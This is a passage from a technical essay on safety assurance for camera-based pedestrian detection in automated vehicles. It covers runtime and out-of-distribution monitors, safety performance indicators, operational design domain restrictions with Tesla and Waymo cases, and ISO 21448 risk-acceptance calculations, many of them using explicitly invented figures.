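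The proportion of missed errors depends on how many inputs are unfamiliar. These experiments used large sets of unfamiliar images, whereas most of what a car encounters is ordinary. The table shows an invented fleet with 100,000 pedestrian encounters, of which 1% are unusual. The network misses pedestrians about twenty times as often in the unusual encounters. The OOD detector is good, flagging 95% of unusual encounters and only 1% of ordinary ones.

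| | Encounters | Alarms | Missed pedestrians | Missed pedestrians with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,000 | 990 | 200 | 2 |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 950 | 40 | 38 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,940 | 240 | 40 |

The out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm for only 40 of the 240 missed pedestrians. Even a perfect one would catch no more, because the other 200 misses happen in encounters that look ordinary. Only 2% of the detector's 1,940 alarms concern a missed pedestrian.

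The detector would flag a larger share of the misses if the network failed more often on unusual inputs. If the network missed half of the people in the unusual encounters, there would be 700 misses in total and the detector would flag about 477 of them, or 68%. OOD detection is therefore most useful for a network that is very reliable on familiar inputs and very unreliable on unusual ones. Before the team includes the monitor in a safety argument, it should count its network's errors on each kind of input to check whether the network fits this description.

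Later work has largely accepted the distinction. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is in distribution. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of aircraft that use cameras to land, describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors. It adds that researchers can still use most existing OOD methods, as long as they evaluate each method by the errors it catches.

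### Checking outputs over time and features inside the network

A monitor can instead check whether a network's outputs make sense from one moment to the next. Yang and Wang wrote a rule to check this for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Any object within 30 metres that the network classifies as a pedestrian must keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. A program converts the rule into a small monitor that uses less than 0.1% of the network's computing time.

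The network broke the rule in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, a low sun blinded the camera and the network lost a pedestrian for twelve frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a person who had just been close to the car had disappeared without leaving the area. It raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios.

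Both failures that the monitor missed were confident misclassifications, such as labelling a pedestrian as a statue. The rule applies only to objects that the network has classified as pedestrians, so it did not cover these errors. It also would not cover the person in the poncho, whom the detector misses in every frame. Because the researchers also used this rule to define a failure, the detection rate of 29 in 31 does not show what share of all dangerous errors the monitor would catch.

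The 100 scenarios produced no false alarms, but the researchers calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, a car that passes 200 pedestrians a day would have about seven false alarms, if each scenario corresponds to one pedestrian encounter.

A monitor can also check the network's internal features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) identifies the features that a network relies on to estimate an aircraft's position. At runtime, the monitor discards the estimate if those features are absent. This could catch a case in which the image looks normal and the output is confident, but the network has based the estimate on something irrelevant. The method would need adapting for a pedestrian detector, because the features of a pedestrian should be absent when the street is empty.

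A monitor for the poncho case therefore needs information that the detector does not use. If the radar tracks something the size of a person and the camera finds nothing there, the car can slow down until the two agree. As with any second channel, this works only if the radar detects what the camera misses.

### Field monitoring in the ISO documents

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers the operation phase, when customers are using the vehicles. The team has to set up a process for monitoring the vehicles in the field and for evaluating and resolving any SOTIF problems. The team must plan this process before release, because a car can only send back data it is equipped to record. The process should find hazards and triggering conditions the team overlooked, as well as changes in the world, such as a new kind of scooter, that make earlier assumptions wrong.

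Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the same period for the AI system, including field risk evaluation, countermeasures and retraining. Suppose recordings from the fleet show that cars have repeatedly detected people in rain capes too late. In the field risk evaluation, the team estimates how often this happens and how severe the harm could be, using observed frequencies instead of assumed ones. If the risk is too high, the team needs a countermeasure that works immediately, such as a lower speed on wet streets, because retraining and the tests that must follow it take longer.

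Finding such cases is difficult because a car that misses a pedestrian does not record a miss. One clue is a late detection, such as when the camera first detects a person at 10 metres and engineers replaying the recording see that the person had been visible since 40 metres. Hard braking, a passenger's complaint or a radar track with no matching camera detection can also lead them to a miss. But if no sensor detected the person, who then stepped aside in time, the fleet data will contain no trace of the event. A low number of reported misses may therefore be due to a poor search rather than a good network.

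### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600 connects field data to the safety case through safety performance indicators (SPIs). Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an SPI as a measured value with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. The standard uses the same definition, according to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. A camera's miss rate of 1% is not an SPI until it has a threshold and is linked to a claim, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives.

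An SPI for the poncho problem could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On wet roads, the car detects a pedestrian too late to stop in at most 2 of every 100,000 encounters |
| Measurement | Number of late detections in the fleet's last 600,000 pedestrian encounters on wet roads |
| Threshold | Fewer than 20 |

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 200 pedestrians a day, a tenth of them on wet roads, passes 600,000 pedestrians on wet roads in 30 days. If the true rate of late detections is exactly 2 in 100,000, the fleet will have 12 on average in that time. The threshold is higher than 12 because the number varies by chance. With a threshold of 20, a fleet that just satisfies the claim has about a 2% chance of a false alert in any 30 days. If the true rate is twice as high, the chance of an alert is about 82%.

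Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one allowed or the start of a trend, and only the history of the whole fleet can show which. This is why a safety performance indicator (SPI) differs from a runtime monitor. An SPI violation may not require any action by an individual car, and sometimes it is visible only in the combined data.

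Lagging SPIs count harm and near misses on the road, such as collisions. Leading SPIs measure things that tend to precede harm, such as failed detections by one sensor or unexpected activations of a safety mechanism. UL 4600 does not accept a set of only lagging SPIs, since the team would have to wait for accidents. It also requires teams to link SPI data to the configuration that produced it, so a team that retrains the detector in the middle of a 30-day period cannot simply add the late detections from the two versions together.

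### Why a surprise counts against the safety case

An SPI violation shows that a claim in the safety case is false. Koopman and Kane explain that the team believed it had considered everything relevant to the claim, but experience in the field has shown that it had not. Besides repairing the car, the team has to find out why the argument seemed convincing, because the same mistake may affect other claims.

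A surprise can be evidence of this kind even when it causes no harm. *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy* (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020) lists three questions to answer with SPIs: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected. Suppose the safety case assumes that one pedestrian encounter in 50,000 combines a poncho, a bin and a wet road, but fleet data show one in 5,000. Even if the cars handled all of these encounters well, the team underestimated the exposure by a factor of ten, and any estimates it made for umbrellas and wheelchairs with the same method are doubtful too.

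A claim can be false even when its SPI shows no violation. For example, the late-detection SPI does not count a person whom no sensor ever detects. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose indicators that check the SPIs themselves. If a collision happens without an earlier violation of a leading SPI, for instance, the team needs better leading SPIs.

Ratiu and colleagues describe several responses to a violation, such as lowering the speed, banning certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. The team may also have to change the software, the training data or the safety case. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures may come too late, or that the team may not find the cause in time.

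### "We will monitor it" as a reason for release

Suppose the team knows that the detector misses people in ponchos but proposes to release the car anyway and "monitor it". If this means a runtime monitor, it can be a safety measure, but the team has to show that the monitor responds to this particular failure within the 1.4 seconds and that the car's response prevents the collision. The team can test this in staged encounters with people in ponchos and include the measured result in its estimate of the remaining risk. A general OOD detector's good score on other datasets is not sufficient evidence.

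If the promise refers to field monitoring, the numbers are much less favourable. The fleet of 1,000 cars encounters the combination of poncho, bin and wet road about four times a day. If the cars detect the person too late every time, the SPI reaches its threshold of 20 after about five days. If the team then needs another week to send out a repair, the cars will have had about 48 encounters with a person they could not stop for. The SPI has worked as designed, but every event it counted put somebody in danger, and the team learned from it only what the failed test had already shown.

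Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, warn developers not to set low goals for the first release on the grounds that later updates will fix the problems. In their framework, all SPIs must be satisfied when the vehicles enter service, so a team that expects one to fail from the first day does not meet this requirement. Developers have little data at that point and cannot yet be very confident that the SPIs are satisfied. Field monitoring is meant to increase that confidence.

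Field monitoring is appropriate once the team has other reasons to think the risk is acceptable. Suppose the retrained detector misses fewer than 1% of people in ponchos in staged tests. At an estimated four encounters a day, the fleet should then average at most one such miss in about 25 days. The team can use field data to check both the estimate and how well the staged encounters represent real ones. To prevent injuries, monitoring also needs a signal that appears before anyone is hurt, such as disagreement between radar and camera, and a person with the authority to slow or stop the fleet the same day.

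The team can already stage the poncho scene on a closed road with a dummy, so it doesn't need to learn about this failure from customers' journeys. If it releases the car without running that test, it will be testing the car on pedestrians who never agreed to take part. Defenders of early release can fairly argue that some dangers only appear on the road and that every manufacturer must therefore learn from its customers' journeys, but this argument applies to failures that nobody has found yet.

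## Restricting the operational design domain

A team that knows about the poncho failure but has no repair ready can keep the car away from the streets and weather in which the failure happens. Clause 8.3.3 of ISO 21448, "Functional restrictions", covers this measure. According to Becker and colleagues' summary of the 2019 text, the manufacturer can either let the car keep operating with less authority, for example at no more than 30 km/h on wet streets, or block the function in that use case altogether. Blocking it narrows the operational design domain (ODD).

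For their generic motorway system, Becker and colleagues suggest blocking the function on reversible lanes without an adequate barrier against oncoming traffic, on roads that pedestrians or cyclists may use, and on roads without lane markings, landmarks or a reliable vehicle to follow. The main advantage of such restrictions is that they can also reduce the risk from unknown unsafe scenarios. For example, keeping the car off roads with pedestrians avoids almost all pedestrian clothing, including kinds that nobody on the team has thought of, while retraining on ponchos helps only with ponchos and perhaps similar clothing.

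Under UL 4600, the ODD is part of the claim the team has to defend. According to UL, the safety case must include a credible argument that the vehicle will detect and classify relevant objects within its intended ODD, whatever sensors it has. If the team excludes wet streets, the claim changes from "the car detects pedestrians on urban streets" to "the car detects pedestrians on dry urban streets". The new claim is easier to support, but the team must also show that the car stays on dry streets. The team also has to work out what happens when the car leaves its ODD, since rain can start during a trip.

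### When an exclusion lowers the risk

About a tenth of the fleet's pedestrian encounters, or 20,000 a day, are on wet roads, and about four of these involve the poncho and the bin. Excluding wet streets would prevent these four only if several conditions hold that the written ODD cannot guarantee.

The team first has to state the condition in terms that an ODD can contain. ISO 34503 provides a standard vocabulary and format for describing an ODD. Its 2022 draft has headings for rainfall, snowfall, particulates, illumination, road surfaces and temporary structures, among others. A statement can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it conditionally, as in "rain, but only up to 30 km/h". The draft also has a heading for objective boundaries. "Wet" would need a measurable limit, such as a rate of rainfall or a depth of water on the road.

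The car, or whoever dispatches it, must then recognise the condition in time. A map can show a reversible lane years in advance, a forecast gives hours of warning of rain, and a sensor may give only seconds. The scope of ISO 34503 excludes the monitoring requirements for ODD attributes and the basic procedures for testing them, although one clause of the draft is headed "Monitoring ODD". A team can therefore write an ODD that follows the standard even if the car cannot detect that it has left the ODD.

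The system cannot rely on drivers for this either. Becker and colleagues point out that a driver may not know what counts as a suitable barrier beside a reversible lane, so the system has to decide, perhaps by combining a map with camera or radar data. In a footnote, they mention the more conservative option of blocking the function on all reversible lanes. This would exclude some safe roads but set a boundary that the car can recognise reliably.

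If the condition appears mid-trip, the car must also be able to respond safely, because stopping or handing over has risks of its own. If an injury in either situation is equally serious, the exclusion lowers the risk only if

*xe* < *nrh*

Here *n* is the number of dangerous encounters per day without the exclusion, *r* is the share of them that the car avoids by recognising the condition in time, and *h* is the chance that such an encounter injures somebody. *x* is the number of trips per day that the car has to break off, and *e* is the chance that breaking one off injures somebody.

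Suppose the car avoids 90% of the four daily encounters, and only one in ten would have caused an injury, because the pedestrian usually gets out of the way. The exclusion then prevents 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 injuries a day. If rain interrupts an average of 500 trips a day, the exclusion is worthwhile only if fewer than about one interruption in 1,400 injures anyone. A car that parks in a quiet side street could probably meet that limit, but one that stops in a live lane at dusk might not.

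The vehicle must also remain useful after the exclusion. Excluding wet streets would eliminate 20,000 pedestrian encounters a day, only four of them dangerous. A shuttle on a dry industrial estate would lose little work, but a taxi service would lose a tenth of its work, probably when demand is highest.

Manufacturers cannot use this remedy for a level 5 vehicle, because its ODD is unlimited according to the scope of ISO 34503. If they exclude snow, for example, the vehicle is no longer level 5.

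### From snowfall to a costume

The table applies these requirements to five conditions that might make a camera-based detector miss a pedestrian.

| Condition | Can the ODD state it? | Can the car recognise it in time? | Can the car respond safely mid-trip? | Can the product do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowfall | Yes | Usually, by forecast and sensors | Usually, if it starts gently | In most cities, but not in Oslo |
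| Night | Yes | Yes, from the clock | Yes, by finishing before sunset | A daytime shuttle can, a taxi service cannot |
| Low sun | Yes, as an angle to the road | Mostly, by calculation | Often, by taking another street | Usually |
| Steam from a street vent | Yes | Rarely | By slowing down, but not by leaving the ODD | Only by avoiding streets with vents |
| Pedestrian in an unusual costume | Only in words | No | No | No |

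Night is the easiest condition to recognise, because sunset times are known years ahead. For most products, though, restricting operation to daytime would lose too much business.

A route planner can predict when a car will face low sun, because the date, time and place determine the sun's position and a map gives the direction of each road. At a latitude of 50° around the equinoxes, the sun is less than 10° above the horizon for about an hour after sunrise and an hour before sunset. The planner could avoid streets that point towards the sun during those hours. The calculation doesn't cover reflections from a building's glass front or a wet road, so the car would still need to detect glare through the camera.

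At 50 km/h, a car passes through five metres of steam in about 0.4 seconds, too quickly for a driver or a remote assistant to take over. If the ODD excluded steam, the car would leave the ODD and re-enter it within a second, and a pedestrian could be standing in the steam. The sensible requirement is for the car to slow down before any cloud that blocks its sensors, which means keeping steam inside the ODD and designing the car to deal with it.

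Excluding costumes from the operational design domain fails for the same reason as excluding ponchos. The car cannot recognise them in time, and the manufacturer cannot control who crosses the street. The manufacturer could instead keep the car away from a carnival route on the day of the parade. This would avoid most of the costumes in the city, but not someone walking home in costume from a party on another day.

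For the poncho, "no wet streets" is such a substitute, and it works to the extent that people wear ponchos only in the rain. A substitute is more useful when it covers more of the dangerous cases and fewer other cases. The team can measure both from traffic recordings before it decides.

### Failures that no description of a scene can exclude

Some failures do not depend on any condition of the scene, so excluding a condition from the operational design domain (ODD) would not prevent them. For example, a detector may find a person in one image and miss the same person in another taken a tenth of a second later, with the same rain, light, road and clothing. The images differ only in details that affect the network's internal features and that no ODD attribute describes.

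Whether a scene falls inside an ODD depends only on the scene's attributes. If two scenes have the same attributes, every possible ODD includes both or excludes both. When the network fails on one and succeeds on the other, the team can exclude the failure only by also excluding the success. If such failures are scattered across all kinds of weather and all kinds of street, only an empty ODD excludes them all.

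Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained network, which could narrow this gap only if engineers can translate the results into terms they can use for safety analysis. They expect this translation to be a substantial challenge. Even a result that engineers can understand, such as "people whose legs blend into the road", may describe a condition that the car cannot identify from a map. A monitor inside the network might still respond to such cases, and Ryan and McDermid suggest that the car might tolerate a brief departure from the network's domain. After retraining, the team has to examine the network again, because restrictions that suited the old version may be too wide or too narrow for the new one.

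### Whether a team can define its failures away

If a team may redraw the ODD after every failed test, the ODD could end up containing only the situations the network already handles. The safety case would then be true, but no one could tell from it whether the car is safe. For example, limiting the ODD to "pedestrians in ordinary clothing" would exclude the poncho, the costume and the construction worker without any change to the car.

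Conditions excluded from the ODD stay within the analysis if the car can foreseeably enter them. Becker and colleagues list a driver trying to engage the system outside its ODD as a potential triggering event that could lead to the car leaving its lane or the road. Each exclusion therefore requires the team to analyse what happens when somebody ignores or misunderstands it, or when a change in the weather takes the car outside the ODD. A team that excludes people wearing ponchos, for example, still has to address the original problem of what the car does when one steps into the road.

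The ODD also has to fit the place where the vehicles will work. An ODD that excludes rain may suit a test fleet in Arizona, but a service restricted to it in Bergen, where it rains on more than half the days of the year, could not operate for much of the year. A reviewer can check the fit by using weather records to estimate how many hours of driving the ODD allows and comparing that with the operator's plan. If the ODD allows nine hours on an average day and the operator plans for eighteen, either the plan is wrong or the cars will drive outside their ODD.

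Under these replies, a team can still use a functional restriction for its purpose, which is to set a boundary where the network begins to fail. If tests show that the detector is reliable when visibility is at least 200 metres, a limit on visibility is legitimate, provided the car can measure it. If the car's sensor may read up to 25% too high, the limit must be set at a reading of 250 metres. This limit will change how the fleet drives, because cars will stop or stay parked in fog. Excluding ponchos would not change how the fleet drives, and it would still meet about four of them a day. Comparing the fleet's routes and operating hours before and after a restriction is a good way to check whether it has reduced anyone's risk.

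### Published limits for a level 3 system

In June 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permitted Mercedes-Benz to deploy Drive Pilot, a level 3 system, on certain motorways in daylight at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. An outsider can check the time and the speed, and can check the rain if "heavy" is suitably defined. The permit also excluded any other weather found to affect the system's performance. This exclusion is much closer to defining failures away, because it is based on the failure instead of the weather. It can still protect people if the car reliably detects that its performance is getting worse.

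### Tesla and reduced visibility

A US investigation is examining the ability of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) to detect when its cameras can't see well enough. FSD is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone, so the driver has to take over when this happens. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect degraded camera performance. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists nine crashes in conditions such as glare or airborne obscurants. One person died and one was injured.

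In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine. Under the requirements above, low sun is easy to state and fairly easy to predict, but these cars relied on the dazzled cameras to recognise its effect.

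On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a later stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. In August the agency was still collecting evidence. In its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of its questions, including one about modifications and updates.

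### Waymo and flooded roads

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, has used restrictions of this kind repeatedly in 2026. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Flooding is an easy condition to specify, but the car responded wrongly even though it had recognised it.

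The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Because this restriction relies on forecasts and maps, it does not depend on what a car does once it has reached the water. NHTSA recorded the restriction as an interim remedy for the recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles, and required Waymo to file a description of the final remedy.

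Floods stopped Waymo's cars again on 18 November, when several got stuck in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, as Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* adds that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but paused the service only at around 11 a.m. The April restriction concerned higher-speed roads, which may be why it did not keep these cars away. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that five days later, Waymo paused rides ahead of a storm forecast for Thanksgiving week. This is a safer use of the forecast, but it leaves the whole area without the service, including streets that would have stayed dry enough to drive on.

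### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Freeway construction zones were harder to exclude than floods. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' recognition of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area then drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

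Waymo restricted freeway driving again, changed the software to recognise such zones better and slow down in them, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Eight more incidents in closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

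The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November because they repeatedly entered construction zones, which it called an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo then left freeways in all its markets, although the order covered only California. A recall of 4,488 vehicles followed, and on 30 November the remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways while Waymo worked on a permanent fix.

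Excluding only construction zones would have been a narrower restriction, but the cars could not reliably recognise the zones, and crews can close a lane between one trip and the next. A ban on all freeways can be enforced with a map, but it also keeps the cars off freeways with no closed lanes. That is a major sacrifice for a company that had offered public freeway rides for only a year.

The repeated halts also show why a restriction is hard to lift. While driverless cars stay off freeways, they have no failures there, but they also produce no evidence that the repair works. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, and Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company will have to prove its vehicles can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes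 and other complex road conditions before driverless trips can resume.

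## Choosing between acceptance, mitigation, monitoring and restriction

Waymo restricted its cars after they had driven into floodwater and closed lanes. A team that finds a failure in testing can act earlier, but it first has to decide how much risk is acceptable so it can tell whether it needs a restriction or any other measure. In ISO 21448, clause 6.5 covers setting this acceptance criterion, and clause 7.4 covers judging the car's response to a triggering condition.

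### Setting an acceptance criterion

Clause 6.5 comes after hazard identification and before the search for triggering conditions. A team that follows this order sets its criterion before it knows about the person in the poncho, which makes it harder to pick a criterion that the failure would meet. The team needs no criterion for a hazard that causes no harm or that people can generally control, but it has to document the evidence that the hazard is harmless or controllable.

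For every other hazard, the team needs a reason why some level of risk is acceptable. Betschinske and colleagues list four rationales that ISO 21448 names and the data each one requires.

| Rationale | The risk is acceptable if | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good") | The new system is at least as safe as comparable ones already in use | Criteria for those systems |
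| Positive risk balance | The system prevents more harm than it causes | An analysis of how much risk it removes |
| ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") | Further reduction would not be reasonably practicable | A study of which further measures are feasible |
| MEM ("minimal endogenous mortality") | The system adds very little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group | Mortality statistics |

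As railway engineers usually apply MEM, a new system may add at most one death a year per 100,000 people exposed to it.

The choice of rationale can change the decision. Suppose a car already hits fewer pedestrians than comparable cars do, and a cheap software change would halve the remaining risk. Under GAMAB the team could leave the car as it is, but under ALARP it would have to make the change.

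An annex to ISO 21448 derives a criterion for an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. This must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between those collisions is

*B* = *M*/*A*

where *M* is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and *A* is the yearly number of rear-end collisions. The annex takes the highest estimate of *M* and the lowest estimate of *A*, which gives the strictest limit. Suppose drivers in an invented country cover 600 to 700 billion kilometres a year and cause 100,000 to 120,000 rear-end collisions. *B* is then 7 million kilometres. With a safety factor of 2, the system may brake without reason at most once in 14 million kilometres.

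Betschinske and colleagues point out that many unnecessary braking events cause no collision, so this comparison sets a stricter limit than it needs to. They also note that an emergency brake cannot prevent every rear-end collision, so the comparison may overestimate the harm it prevents, which would make the limit too lenient.

A criterion can be a comparison instead of a rate. In the January 2021 draft, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted steering correction by a lane-keeping assistant with a gust of side wind, whose effect drivers can control.

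### The two parts of clause 7.4

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* quotes the two-part test in the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. The residual risk of the system causing a hazardous event must be lower than the acceptance criteria, and there must be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users".

If the car fails either part, the team modifies the function and repeats the analysis with the new specification. If it passes both, the team plans the verification and validation. Acceptance under clause 7.4 is provisional until these confirm the estimate.

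The rule about specific road users matters because an average can hide a large risk to a small group. Suppose a car passes 20 pedestrians an hour, and one in 500 of them uses a wheelchair. The car hits one in a million of the wheelchair users it passes, but only one in a billion of the other pedestrians. In 10 million hours, it hits 0.4 wheelchair users and 0.2 other pedestrians on average. The total of 0.6 is below a limit of one collision in 10 million hours, so a team that looked only at the total could release the car. But wheelchair users, who are only 0.2% of the people the car passes, suffer two thirds of the collisions, and their risk per encounter is a thousand times that of other pedestrians.

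The rule applies only to known scenarios, so a team that never tests its detector with wheelchairs will not find that it has broken the rule. Clause 11 still requires the team to provide evidence about the risk from unknown scenarios. Once a test has revealed the failure, the team can no longer rely on the average.

The quoted wording does not specify who counts as "specific road users" or how to measure their risk. Wheelchair users clearly qualify, but people wearing ponchos could too. The sensible reading covers anyone whom a known failure puts at much higher risk than others, since protection should not depend on whether a group has a familiar name.

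### The order of questions

None of the three documents contains a checklist for failures found by a test generator. Together they imply six questions, but the order below and some of the steps are reconstructions.

| Question | Basis in the documents | In the texts or reconstructed? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the scene occur? | ISO 21448 ties triggering conditions to scenarios and considers misuse that is reasonably foreseeable | Reconstructed for generated images |
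| Is it inside the ODD? | ISO/PAS 8800 requires a definition of the input space | The definition is in the text, its use to sort failures is reconstructed |
| Does the error affect what the vehicle does? | ISO 21448 defines hazards at vehicle level, and ISO/PAS 8800 requires the AI team to report unmet requirements to the vehicle-level team | In the texts |
| How often does this happen? | ISO 21448 mentions the probability of encountering triggering conditions | In the text, but with no duty to calculate it |
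| How bad is the result? | Clause 6.4 of ISO 21448 covers severity and controllability | In the text, but earlier in the process |
| Which measure is sufficient? | ISO 21448 has the test in clause 7.4 and the measures in clause 8, and UL 4600 requires an argument that the risk is acceptable | The test and the measures are in the texts, the choice between measures is reconstructed |

The reconstructed order starts with the questions that take the least work to answer. Someone who knows the local roads can often tell within minutes whether a scene can occur, while estimating how often it occurs may take months of recordings.

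If the scene cannot occur and no real scene triggers the same weakness, the team can dismiss the failure. If the scene can occur but the resulting risk passes both parts of clause 7.4, the team can accept it. Otherwise the team has to mitigate the failure, monitor for it or restrict the ODD, and then re-estimate the risk with the measure in place.

The ODD question does not settle a case by itself, because the hazard analysis in ISO 21448 also covers conditions outside the ODD.

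Hawkins divides the input space into a semantic part, which follows the ODD, and a syntactic part, which covers properties of the data such as image size and resolution. This division helps with generated images, because a scene can be inside the ODD while the image has a format that the car's camera never produces. In that case, the team should recreate the scene in the right format before it decides how to handle the failure.

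### A figure with two blended heads

Suppose the image generator merges two pedestrians into one body with two heads that blend together, and the detector misses it. People would still recognise a human figure and expect the car to brake, even though such a figure could not appear on a real road.

Some real scenes look similar, such as a parent carrying a child on their shoulders, two people hugging at the kerb, or one person standing half behind another. The detector may also have trouble with any head of unusual shape, in which case hoods, helmets and loads carried on the head could have the same effect. The team collects several hundred such scenes and compares the detector's results on them with its results for people who stand apart and have nothing on their heads.

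If the detector does equally well on both sets, the team can dismiss the failure. The team should record the image, the reason for dismissing it, the scenes it tested and the version of the detector, since a retrained network might fail on the real scenes. In a UL 4600 safety case, this record would be the evidence for the claim that the failure is irrelevant.

If the detector often misses people who overlap, the failure is more urgent than it seemed from the strange image. If one pedestrian encounter in 50 involves such a pair, a car with 20 encounters an hour meets a pair every two and a half hours. The candidate triggering condition is now "two people whose outlines overlap", and the team continues with the remaining questions.

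### A pedestrian in street steam at night

Steam rises from vents in the streets of some cities and can hide a pedestrian at night. The scene can occur and is inside the ODD of a taxi service that operates around the clock. To find out whether the error leads to a collision, and how often, the team multiplies four numbers, all of them invented here:

| Factor | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Encounters with a pedestrian hidden by steam at night | 0.001 per hour |
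| Share of these pedestrians that the camera network misses | 5% |
| Share of those that the other sensors also miss | 10% |
| Share of those cases that end in a collision | 20% |

The result is 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.000001, or one collision in a million hours. If the team's budget for this condition is one collision in 10 million hours, the risk is ten times too high and the team cannot accept it.

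Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 contains a similar calculation, which *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* sets out as

*A*ₕ = *R* × *P*(*E*) × *P*(*C*) × *P*(*S*)

Here *A*ₕ is the acceptable rate of harm and *R* is the rate of hazardous behaviour. The other factors are the probabilities that the behaviour occurs where it can do harm, that nobody prevents the harm, and that the harm is severe enough to count. For the steam, a factor of 20% replaces these three. *R* can therefore be at most 1 in 10 million divided by 0.2, or one failure to respond in 2 million hours. At 0.001 encounters per hour, this allows one failure in 2,000 encounters, but the car currently fails in one of 200. By the same reasoning as the 3/*T* bound, about 6,000 staged encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a repaired car meets this limit.

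The paper criticises the annex for treating each hazardous behaviour alone, although several can lead to the same harm. The team has to add up the rates for steam, ponchos, low sun and any other condition that could make the car hit a pedestrian, so the rate allowed for steam can only be part of the total allowed for the vehicle. If ten conditions each reached that total, the car would have ten times as many collisions as the criterion allows.

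The next table compares a runtime monitor with a route restriction. The monitor prevents 90% of the collisions, for instance by detecting the steam and slowing the car. The restriction avoids 95% of the streets with steam vents and is assumed to prevent 95% of the encounters. The right-hand column shows the results if the other sensors share the camera's weakness and miss 50% of the people it misses, instead of 10%. This could happen if the car's second sensor is a lidar, because steam could impair lidar as fog does.

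| Collisions in 10 million hours (budget: 1) | Other sensors miss 10% | Other sensors miss 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 10 | 50 |
| Monitor catches 90% | 1 | 5 |
| Car avoids 95% of such streets | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Both measures | 0.05 | 0.25 |

With the monitor alone, the risk equals the budget. That is not enough, because clause 7.4 requires a risk lower than the criterion, and an estimate like this also needs some margin. Avoiding the streets is enough if the other sensors miss 10%, but not if they miss 50%. Only the two measures together keep the risk below the budget in both columns.

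The rule about specific road users leads to a stricter result. A pedestrian hidden by steam has a 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit in each encounter. The route restriction reduces the number of such encounters but doesn't make them less dangerous for people on the remaining streets. Someone who repairs steam pipes at night and is in the path of 100 of these cars a year has about a 10% chance of being hit that year, or about 1% with the monitor. Even if only one collision in 100 were fatal, their yearly risk of death with the monitor would be 1 in 10,000, ten times the usual MEM limit. A monitor that catches 99% of these cases would bring the risk down to that limit. This may be feasible, since a cloud that fills the lane is easier to detect than a person inside it.

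The same reasoning applies in a city with so few vents that a car meets a hidden pedestrian only once in 100,000 hours. The collision rate would be 1 in 100 million hours, well within the budget. A team that considered only average risk could accept that rate, but the repair worker would be in as much danger as before.

### Heavy snowfall

In the last example, the generator adds heavy snow to recorded streets and the detector misses many of the pedestrians. Whether the ODD includes heavy snow matters more here than whether such snow occurs, since it does.

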